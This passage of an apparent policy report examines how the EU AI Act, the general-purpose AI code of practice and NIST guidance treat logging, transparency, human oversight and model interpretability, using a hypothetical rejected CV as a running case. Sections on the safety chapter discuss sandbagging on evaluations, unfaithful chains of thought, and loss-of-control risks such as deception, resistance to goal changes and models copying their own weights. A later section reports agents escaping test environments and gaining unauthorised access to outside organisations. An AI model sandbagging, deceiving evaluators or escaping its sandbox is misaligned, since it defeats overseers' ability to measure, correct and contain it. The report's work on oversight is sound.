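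Annex IV, which lists what the technical documentation must contain, requires more detail about the model itself. Point 2 covers the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, and "the relevance of the different parameters". It also covers the architecture, the training data, the test reports, and an assessment of the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs. For a simple scoring formula, a provider could satisfy the phrase about parameters by listing the weight of each criterion, but a language model has billions of parameters, and nobody can state the relevance of each one. A strict authority could ask for some account of internal computation under this heading, and researchers have experimented with filing circuits as evidence under Annex IV, but the text does not clearly require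 such an account.

The retention periods also differ. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, whereas logs must generally be kept for at least six months. An applicant who complains after eight months may find that the record of her own case is gone, even though the general description of the system still exists. Separately, she may have a right under Article 86 to an explanation of the deployer's decision.

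### The dispute over explainability methods

Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether these articles oblige providers to use explainability methods. Panigutti and colleagues, several of them from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, argued in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (2023) that the proposed Act neither required such methods nor banned black-box models. They thought lawmakers were right to rely on documentation and human oversight, because explainability methods were still being researched and had known technical limits. Their case study of software that monitors students during exams, as Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci recount in *From Regulation to Interaction* (2025), illustrated how a provider could build in transparency and oversight even where decisions were not inherently interpretable.

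Others read the Act as a demand for explanations. Dhaini and colleagues write that it requires both transparency and explainability, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* makes a similar claim. The best textual support for this reading is the word "correctly" in Article 14(4)(c). An overseer who sees only a score cannot easily tell whether it rests on an irrelevant detail, and so has arguably not interpreted it correctly. Recital 72 of the final Act also refers to enabling deployers to understand how the system works, which sounds more like Parliament's unsuccessful amendment than like Article 13.

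Panigutti and colleagues seem to be right that the Act imposes no general duty to create interpretation tools. Article 14 refers only to the tools "available", and a recital cannot add a duty that the articles leave out. But if people cannot use a particular system's output appropriately without some account of the reasons for it, Article 13 requires the provider to supply one, by any method. This duty depends on how the system is used. It is probably weak for a program that sorts applications by language and stronger for one whose score leads directly to rejection.

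The explainability method a provider adopts may not satisfy the law. According to Dhaini and colleagues, Fresz and colleagues (2025) analysed explanation requirements in European and German law and found that different laws require different properties. Current techniques often fell short, particularly on fidelity (whether an explanation matches what the model did) and on estimates of confidence in the explanation.

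To learn how practitioners see the problem, Dhaini and colleagues contacted 50 people and interviewed eight, all based in Europe, between December 2024 and March 2025. The eight worked in law, consulting, AI governance, sales and research, and had at least five years' experience each. They agreed that the field has no standard definition of explainability and that explanations must suit their audience. One said that SHAP, a common technique that scores how much each input contributed to an output, was too technical for most end users. An account executive complained that the Act "does not specify what exactly counts as transparent or interpretable". Several expected that where the duties were vague, companies would provide the cheapest explanation that complied.

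The interviews cannot show how common these views are, because there were only eight interviewees, all volunteers, and some were found through personal contacts. Their prediction of box-ticking cannot be checked yet because the high-risk duties do not yet apply. Two of them also described a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy as if it were settled, which the interviews could not test. The complaint about missing guidance is better supported, since none of the harmonised standards meant to provide that guidance existed at the time of the interviews. Interviewees asked for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out a compliance strategy safely, and for rules tailored to each sector.

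### What the Commission ordered from the standards bodies

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, with separate entries for logging, transparency and human oversight. It adds almost no substance on these three areas, since for each it requires specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements" of the corresponding article. The committee writing the standards must therefore decide how much help with interpretation is enough.

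The more important general conditions require standards to use a common set of terms and not to define a word in a way that contradicts the Act's legislative intent. Where applicable, standards must include objectively verifiable criteria. They must also reflect the state of the art, which the European Commission defines as techniques that experts accept as good practice, not necessarily the latest research at an experimental stage. Methods for finding circuits are probably still too experimental to qualify. Parliament's amendment contained a similar limit, so it might not have produced a duty to study mechanisms either.

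Technical documentation, which Article 11 requires, has no separate standard. Under the request, CEN and CENELEC must cover it in the other standards, especially the one on quality management, which deals with how a company organises itself. The detailed requirements for the document most likely to describe a model's logic therefore come partly from that standard.

The drafts appear under conflicting numbers. An older information sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public portal on quality and standards, lists prEN 18229-1 as a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, with accuracy and robustness in part 2. ("prEN" marks a draft European standard.) The committee has since split the subjects into three parts. The inner pages of the current draft of part 1 are headed 18226-1, apparently by mistake. The structure in late 2026 is as follows.

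| Document | Subject | Related article | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Draft of May 2026, sent to national bodies for comment |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | In development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Draft, which the German body DIN issued in August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging, at international level | 12, through prEN 18229-1 | Final draft |
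| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Published in 2026 |

CEN and CENELEC's draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has two main clauses. Clause 5, on record-keeping, starts from the concept of an event and links the general requirements to levels of traceability. The provider must identify which events to log and continually reassess that choice. Clause 5.4 covers storage, retention, protection of the log and privacy. Clause 5.5 sorts events by the purposes in Article 12: hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications, post-market monitoring and monitoring by the deployer. A further clause repeats the Act's list for remote biometric identification. Clause 6, about a page long, covers what the provider must include in the technical documentation and the instructions for use.

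None of the headings concerns the reasons for an output. A provider might log reasons as events that help the deployer monitor the system, but the draft's structure follows Article 12, which does not require them. The draft also makes ISO/IEC 24970 part of its requirements by reference. StandICT.eu's catalogue entry for that standard, *Artificial intelligence*, describes common logging capabilities and an information model for use with a risk management system. What a company logs will therefore depend heavily on which risks it has identified. A company that never considered discrimination against older applicants as a risk may not have logged what an investigator would need to detect it.

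StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the scope of the transparency draft in general terms, as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market. The draft on oversight gives more detail about interpretation. Clause 5.6 in the contents list of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is called "Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools". It takes up about a page, with one part on support for the people in charge of oversight and another on their training material. The surrounding clauses are several times as long and cover when people review outputs, how alerts reach them, and how they can disregard, override or reverse a result.

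A separate clause on automation bias includes testing for it, which Buscemi and colleagues do not propose. The seven checks for human agency and oversight in their scheme all concern controls, such as whether an operator can take over and whether tamper-evident logs exist. None measures whether an overseer interprets outputs correctly. A provider could test this without access to the model's internals by showing recruiters a set of scores, some known to be wrong, and counting how many of the wrong ones they catch.

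### One rejected CV

Suppose a software company sells a program that sends each CV and job description to another developer's language model, with instructions to return a score out of 100 and a short reason. A hospital group uses the program to fill a post in its payroll office, with a cut-off of 60. One applicant, who has done payroll work for eleven years, gets 48, and a recruiter confirms the rejection. The log might contain the following, using the kinds of fields Bisconti and Galisai suggest, such as inputs, outputs and the model's identity and version.

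| Logged item | Example entry | What an overseer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 March 2028, 10:14:07 | Which run of the system produced the score |
| Versions | Model, instructions to the model, cut-off | Whether anything had changed since the last tests |
| Input | Text extracted from the CV; job description | Whether the model received the whole CV |
| Output | 48; "limited payroll experience" | What the recruiter saw |
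| Human action | Rejection confirmed at 10:14:19 | That the review took at most twelve seconds |
| Warning | Rejections this week far above the usual rate | That other applicants may have the same problem |

The logged reason is plainly wrong. An overseer who opens the extracted text may find that the program lost the second page of the CV, which contained most of the experience. That would be enough to explain the error without looking inside the model. The twelve seconds are also good evidence that the hospital's human oversight was nominal.

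If the text was complete, the log is much less helpful for this one applicant, because it contains a false reason for the score and not the actual cause. Many entries together may still show a pattern. For example, the overseer could compare applicants with similar experience and find that those with foreign degrees score 15 points lower on average. This behavioural evidence would exist only because somebody had kept the outputs. Repeating the original run could be difficult, because the language model's developer may have retired the version listed in the log.

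The recruiter also has the instructions for use, which might state that the score ranks applicants and is not a probability of success, that the provider tested the program on 4,000 applications for office jobs, that experienced recruiters disagreed most often with scores between 45 and 60, and that results are less reliable for people trained abroad. A recruiter who has read this knows to check the CV when an applicant scores 48, and can interpret the output in the sense of Article 13. But the recruiter cannot learn from the instructions whether this particular score of 48 is wrong.

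The technical documentation is mainly for the authorities, and neither the recruiter nor the applicant would normally see it. Under Annex IV, it would name the language model and explain how the provider integrated it, what the provider optimised, and the test results for different groups. An inspector might learn that the provider adjusted its instructions to the model until the scores matched the hospital's past shortlists. If the hospital had tended to overlook people with foreign degrees in those shortlists, that adjustment is a likely source of the pattern in the log. The provider probably has no access to the language model's weights, and the model's developer has separate duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

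An inspector with all these records could make a strong case that the system treats foreign degrees unfairly, and could order the provider to correct it. The records would not show whether the model reacts to the name of the university, the applicant's presumed nationality, or the way foreign CVs describe jobs. The provider needs to know this for its correction to work on cases outside its tests.

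### Neutral wording and the value of a log

In its request, the European Commission argues that technology-neutral, performance-based standards give companies, especially small ones, equal conditions. In a fast-moving field, neutral wording also avoids locking in outdated methods. Had lawmakers prescribed an explainability method in 2021, they might well have picked one designed for models with a few dozen inputs, and companies would now have to apply it to language models. Neutral wording also means that if interpretability research produces reliable tools, they become "available" in the sense of Article 14 without an amendment to the law. Until then, however, a provider may choose the least revealing method that an assessor will accept.

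Bisconti and Galisai argue that AI incidents and near misses are often discovered only when someone analyses the logs afterwards. They therefore want tamper-proof records with synchronised clocks for safety-relevant functions. For systems that act through other software, they want the log to include every tool call and its parameters. They also argue that general standards cannot set thresholds, because an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation may be unacceptable in medicine. Logs at least give sector authorities the data to apply their own thresholds. StandICT.eu lists a Piercosma Bisconti Lucidi as chair for the transparency draft. If this is the same Bisconti, as seems likely, he is partly defending work he took part in.

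Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a log must be more than complete and unaltered to count as evidence. The paper considers yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether protected data left a company. To support such a finding, a record must classify the events in the law's categories, for example by marking a file as protected data. It must also contain the relation on which the answer depends, such as which message derived from which file.

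In one of Janssen's examples, one AI agent is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and another in the same organisation is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. Every action in the log is permitted, but a regulator needs to know whether information from the documents reached the traders, which a list of permitted actions cannot show.

The rejected CV raises the same difficulty. Article 14 requires that people can override the system. The log shows that the recruiter confirmed the rejection after twelve seconds. It doesn't show whether the recruiter had the authority to keep an applicant who fell below the cut-off, or enough time to use that authority. The log would also need to record the recruiter's permissions at that moment and the time available before the rejection took effect. Janssen accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of Article 12, but argues that it can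 still fail to show that effective oversight was possible under Article 14.

This is hard to fault as logic, because nobody can learn from a record what it doesn't contain. How much it matters in practice depends on how often real logs lack the necessary features and whether investigators can find them elsewhere. For example, the hospital's staff rules might settle the question of authority in a few minutes. Janssen plans an experiment in which three expert panels judge the same cases, one with a plain log, one with added information about what was derived from what, and one with legal categories as well. If the panel with the plain log did as well as the others, the criterion would be false or trivial for that setting. The July 2026 version reports no results.

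Janssen's criterion is also deliberately narrow. It does not cover explainability, transparency, fairness or anything else that concerns a pattern of behaviour, nor what happens inside a model. The better logs Janssen wants would show who could have stopped the rejection, but not why the model gave a 48.

### Late standards and closed meetings

None of these duties binds the seller of a CV program yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes the delays in the timetable. The Commission first requested standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a new one in August 2025. In October 2025, they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). These measures allow them to skip the formal vote on a standard if the earlier consultation of national bodies goes well.

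Lawmakers then delayed the high-risk rules through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing the missing standards as one reason. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. By October 2026 one harmonised standard, on quality management, had come out, and according to European Parliament Research the others were still in development. The European Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act before it can be cited in the Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

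In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, about a lack of transparency in the drafting of the AI standards. The group wanted the Commission to publish the drafting experts' affiliations, along with minutes and working documents, and argued that a few large companies dominate the committee. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the trade unions' bulletin on the work, warns that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements.

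The European Commission replied that seven officials attend the committee as observers and that about a dozen staff commented on all the drafts in a February 2025 review. It maintained that it may check whether a standard matches the law but may not interfere with the technical content. It had earlier told the campaign group that its digital department did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

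The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the EU's Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards but had not ruled on the agendas, minutes and participant lists behind them. Her decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and its review of their work was meaningful. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more open procedures and made a series of suggestions, which her office announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency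 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Her request bears directly on the meaning of Article 14(4)(c). Neither the Act nor the Commission's request specifies how much an overseer must understand to interpret an output correctly, so the answer will probably come from a page or so in the oversight standard. Outsiders would need the minutes to learn whether the committee considered a stronger version and who opposed it. If the Official Journal has not cited that standard by December 2027, the seller of the CV program will have to defend its own answer about how much understanding is enough.

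## The EU code of practice for general-purpose models

The company that sells the CV program did not build the language model inside it, so an inspector who wants to know how the model treats foreign degrees may have to ask the model's developer. A different part of the AI Act sets out the developer's duties. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Its transparency chapter is mostly a form to fill in. Its safety and security chapter is much closer to what AI safety researchers study, although it does not contain the word "interpretability".

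### Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 applies to developers of general-purpose models. According to the law firm Kennedys, they must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. They must also give necessary information to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own systems. In addition, they must publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. Open-source developers do not have to supply the documentation unless their model poses a systemic risk.

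Models with systemic risk also fall under Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties under the article: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the model digitally and physically. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, for example through harm to public health or fundamental rights that can spread widely. The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, in a statement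 that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who chaired the drafting groups, states that adherence to the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. CSET, by contrast, writes that regulators will presume that signatories comply. The Act reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards. Until one exists for these models, developers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the AI Office can still disagree with them.

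### The Model Documentation Form

Signatories of the transparency chapter promise to document each model, give the right people access to the documentation, and protect it from errors and unwanted changes. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, signatories must answer a downstream provider's request within 14 days and keep every version of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

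The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* shows whether each field is meant for the AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers, or some combination. Developers should give downstream providers the fields meant for them without being asked. The AI Office has to request its fields, state a legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. Developers do not have to publish the form.

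These are the fields that come closest to the model's internals:

| Field | What the developer writes | Recommended length | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | A general description, such as "a transformer architecture" | 20 words | All three |
| Design specifications of the model | Key specifications, with reasons and assumptions | 100 words | AI Office, national authorities |
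| Total model size | The number of parameters | None | AI Office sees the number; the others see a range |
| Design specifications of the training process | Main stages, techniques, what the model optimises for, "the relevance of different parameters" | 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Decision rationale | How and why the developer made its key design choices in training | 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |

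A developer can cover all of this in about 720 words. The form has no field for what the model learned. The phrase about parameters resembles one in Annex IV that a strict authority might use to ask for an account of internal computation, but the sample answer shows that the Commission expects much less. In it, the developer starts with random weights, trains the model to predict the next word, and then trains it on human preferences "to align the model with human values". The developer does not have to show that the alignment worked. "Decision rationale" here means the developer's reasons for its own choices, whereas in the ISO specification on explainability, a rationale identifies the causes of a system's decision.

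Other parts of the form require more detail. The developer reports the energy used in training to two significant figures and describes the training data in sections with recommended lengths totaling 1,400 words. This information is useful for other purposes, such as copyright and climate policy.

The seller of the CV program would learn the model's architecture, approximate size and intended uses, what kinds of data it was trained on, and how the developer cleaned that data. The seller would not see the field on measures to detect bias in the training data, which is for authorities only. Seeing it might have prompted the seller to test how the model scores foreign degrees before a hospital used the program. A national inspector could obtain that information through the AI Office, since the form lists assessing high-risk systems built on someone else's model as a reason for such requests.

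Article 53 also requires developers to give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The form has fields for the uses that the developer intends or prohibits and for the kinds of system into which the model can or should not be built, but none for test results or known limitations. A seller who wants to know how often the model misjudges CVs has to ask the developer or run its own tests.

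### From risk tiers to the Model Report

The safety and security chapter has ten commitments. A signatory first writes a safety framework that describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. For the main risks, the framework must define measurable tiers and justify accepting a model that falls below a given tier. Before releasing a model, the signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

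Every signatory has to consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The text lists misalignment, deception and resistance to changes in the model's goals as possible causes.

The company then gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. It can take up to 15 business days longer if it files an interim report and the office believes the company is acting in good faith. The Model Report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is demanding because a regulator can later check whether any of those conditions has occurred. The company must also supply all relevant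 evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that the office can judge the results for itself. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report every six months. It publishes at most a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

Evaluations have to be at least state of the art. The text gives the following examples of methods:

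- question sets, benchmarks and task-based tests
- red-teaming and other adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour
- human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task
- simulations, and stand-ins for tests that involve classified material
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a harmful trait in order to study it

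Almost all of these are behavioural evaluations. Model organisms are a partial exception, because researchers can use them to check whether a probe or other interpretability method finds a trait they know is there.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than a model that already counts as safe, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. After release, the company must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

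### What the safety chapter requires about internals

The chapter does not contain the terms "interpretability" or "white-box". Several passages cover related topics, mainly the chain of thought, which is the intermediate text that many models write before they answer.

| Passage | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators' access after release (Measure 3.5) | Chains of thought, if available | Duty |
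| Evaluation teams' access (Appendix 3.4) | Activations, gradients, raw outputs, chains of thought | Duty "as appropriate" |
| Sources of systemic risk (Appendix 1.3.3) | "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" | Factor to consider when identifying risks |
| Monitoring after release (Measure 3.5) | Hidden chains of thought | Example to take into account |
| Safety mitigations (Measure 5.1) | Removing training data that could make chains of thought unfaithful; new ways to make the reasoning transparent | Examples |
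| Changes in the risk landscape (Measure 7.5) | A chain of thought that people find harder to read | Example of what to report |
| Meaning of internal validity (glossary) | Reasoning traces that represent the model's "inner workings" | Example |

The code mentions activations only once, where it says that evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations". The glossary says that "including" introduces the minimum that a term requires, and that "appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Under these definitions, a company must provide activations whenever an evaluation needs them. Outside evaluators are entitled to the same access, subject to security checks. This is effectively white-box access, and nothing in the Act's high-risk rules or the ISO and ETSI standards comes as close to it.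 However, the company first decides whether an evaluation needs activations, which weakens the requirement, because a company that plans only behavioural tests will usually decide that it does not.

The right to see chains of thought is clearer but covers less. A chain of thought is an output, and it may leave out or misrepresent what determined the answer. The drafters evidently knew this, because the code mentions unfaithful traces as a problem and puts "inner workings" in quotation marks. An evaluator learns something important from finding a plan to deceive in a chain of thought, but much less from finding none.

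Suppose a developer wants to show that its model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, and the model fails most of the relevant tests. The model may lack the skill, or it may have detected the test and deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise this risk. The code suggests training the model further on the task, rewording the instructions, and giving it better tools or more computing time. If the score rises sharply after a little extra training, the model probably had the skill already. A probe for deception might provide independent evidence, and a team could cite Appendix 3.4 to ask for the activations it needs. But the developer can file a complete report without a probe if it makes a good case that its other techniques are state of the art.

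After a serious incident, a company must submit a root cause analysis that describes the harmful outputs and "the factors that contributed to their generation", including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. This is the closest the code comes to requiring an explanation of why a model did something. A strict regulator could argue that the model's internal features are such factors. However, companies only have to report to the best of their knowledge, so a company that never studied its model's internals would have little to report about them.

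### Drift in each chapter

The evidence suggests that the transparency chapter used a narrow meaning of transparency from the start. Its form follows two annexes of the Act, which list documents and facts about development. The form and the annexes both treat transparency as disclosure, as ISO/IEC 12792 does. Someone could complete every field without understanding anything about the model's computation, but no earlier version of these duties is known to have required that understanding. The more important gap is that the form provides less than Article 53 promises, since a downstream provider may receive its whole part of the form without learning the model's limitations.

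The safety chapter combines the two senses of "safety" that Khlaaf wanted to keep apart. It follows the procedure of safety engineering, including an added safety margin, but many of the hazards it covers come from alignment research, such as misalignment with human intent, power-seeking and models that copy their own weights out of the company's control. There is also a clear link to that research through Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning and a prominent voice on AI risk, who chaired a drafting group. By the test for drift, the research meaning has survived unusually well, because companies have to assess misalignment as a source of risk.

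Some of these requirements are weaker in their details. The Model Report must describe the model's propensities, meaning its tendencies to behave in certain ways, but only at a high level. Evaluations cover capabilities, propensities, affordances (such as access to tools) "and/or" effects. Companies must define their risk tiers by capabilities and may also include propensities. A company could therefore argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to escape control, and say little about whether it would try. That argument is legitimate as long as the model is weak, but it offers less protection as models improve.

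The safety chapter uses "transparency" in at least three senses. Under the heading "Public transparency", it means publishing summaries, and this is the only sense that comes with a duty to disclose anything to the public. In the list of safeguards, it means insight into a model's reasoning, and in the list of risk sources, it is a property that a model can lack.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained no performance indicators and told readers not to expect any in the final version. It sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Relying on reports rather than fixed measures of success makes the code more flexible but leaves the AI Office with more to judge.

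### Signatories and the first requests

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. In the summer of 2025, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so xAI has to show by other means that it meets Article 53. The more than 180 signatories mentioned in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) signed a separate code on the transparency of AI-generated content, in which "transparency" mainly means labelling.

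The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, request access to a model for its own evaluations, require companies to reduce risks, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover. Article 92 allows access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The office could probably use this access to study a model's internals if it had the staff. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogue with companies as the office's "first tool of choice". Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

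The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes requests to selected leading developers about protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, what companies did with the evaluators' recommendations, and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

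These topics mostly concern the organisation and its procedures. The question about outside evaluators is the most relevant to interpretability, because the office will learn from the answers what access companies consider "adequate" and whether anyone outside has received activations.

A harder case arose in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office sent both companies requests after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the Act covers models that escape from testing at all.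 Signatories of the safety chapter have promised to assess risks and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. For a serious cybersecurity breach, they have promised an initial report within five days. These commitments give the office a good argument with signatories, although a voluntary code cannot extend the law.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier declared the Act "fully enforced" and mentioned recalls as an option in extreme cases. By early December 2026, however, the only publicly known formal steps were requests for information, with no fines or compulsory model evaluations. Staffing may be part of the reason. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers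 began. The drafting chairs had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit.

### A checklist for Commitment 8

Commitment 8 of the safety chapter concerns who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. On 28 October 2026, the European Commission published a study of how to interpret it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. Companies must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. They must describe this allocation in their safety frameworks. They must also give the people in charge enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

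The study focuses on how responsibilities are allocated because this most needs clarification. It interprets the text by its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist. Under the code itself, one way to comply is to give the monitoring role to an executive who is not also in charge of research or product development.

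An inspector can verify such an arrangement from an organisation chart and a few interviews. It may well improve safety, since a risk officer whose bonus depends on a product launch has a reason to overlook bad test results. But it is evidence about the organisation, and a company could satisfy every item on the checklist with an independent risk officer who knows nothing about the model's internals.

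### Has the code kept up with research?

The best defence of the code is that it can become stricter as methods mature. Like the high-risk rules, it doesn't prescribe a particular technique. It refers instead to the "state of the art", defined as the forefront of relevant research and technology, beyond best practice. This is more ambitious than the Commission's request for high-risk standards, where the same phrase means techniques that experts already accept as good practice. If probes became the most reliable way to detect sandbagging, a signatory that ignored them would arguably be breaking its promise, even though the text hadn't changed.

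That argument depends on someone deciding when a method has reached this point. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the code lets companies define what is relevant and how much justification is adequate. One of the article's examples is the system card for GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway and treated its alignment as the main safeguard. The code gives a less legible chain of thought as an example of something to report, but the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office could challenge that decision, but the code sets no minimum level of legibility.

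Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's development where companies make such value judgements. Companies would have to identify where their decisions fall on the list and explain them, which would make the decisions easier to compare. The proposal seems practical because it requires no new science, but for the same reason it would not produce better evidence about a model's internals. It could still reveal which companies never look for such evidence.

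The other option is to revise the text. The drafting chairs asked the Commission for regular reviews, "such as every 2 years", with emergency updates in rare cases and continuous guidance in between. There is no sign of a revision so far. In November 2026, Martino Lena still wrote of "the next Code revision" as a future event, and the October study interprets the same measures that the drafters published in July 2025. On the chairs' suggested schedule, a first revision would not be due until July 2027. The October study is an example of the guidance meant to fill the gap. It clarifies who should be responsible for risk but leaves open when an evaluator needs a model's activations.

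## NIST's definitions and government purchasing rules

The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act, but its government is a large customer and can set conditions for the companies that sell it AI. Most of these conditions come from the White House's budget office and the government's central purchasing agency. American companies and agencies often rely on NIST's voluntary AI guidance for the meaning of words such as "interpretability". NIST's definition of that word would surprise most interpretability researchers, and the main purchasing documents don't use the word.

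### What happened, how and why

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI, in January 2023 and is now revising it. In the chapter on trustworthiness, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), explainability means "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation". Interpretability means what a system's output signifies in the context of the system's purpose. NIST adds that transparency can answer what happened in a system, explainability how it made a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the decision means to the user. Applied to the bank's lending model, the three words would work roughly like this:

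| NIST's word | Question | Possible answer about a rejected loan | Closest term in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | What happened? | Version 3 of the model gave the application 41 points, and the bank rejected it | Disclosure |
| Explainability | How? | The network combined certain internal features into a low score | Interpretability |
| Interpretability | Why, and what does it mean? | 41 points means a high risk of default, mainly because of the applicant's debts | Explainability |

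This almost reverses the research usage, but some overlap remains because NIST expects an interpretation to cover why the system made a particular prediction, and the true answer may depend on the mechanism.

NIST's advice on explainability is less demanding than its definition. NIST says an organisation can manage the risk from a lack of explainability by describing how the system functions, in terms that suit each user's role and skill. A page on the lending model's architecture and training would arguably follow this advice, although it would represent very little of the mechanism. Elsewhere in the framework, NIST tells organisations to document any trustworthiness characteristics that they will not or cannot measure. The bank could therefore follow the framework by recording that it cannot measure how well anyone understands its model, which would be more honest than making up a score.

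In the framework, transparency means disclosure, as it does in ISO/IEC 12792. NIST defines it as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with the system. This information can include design decisions, training data, the model's structure and who decided to deploy it. NIST warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but says these qualities are hard to verify in an opaque one.

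### The reports behind the definitions

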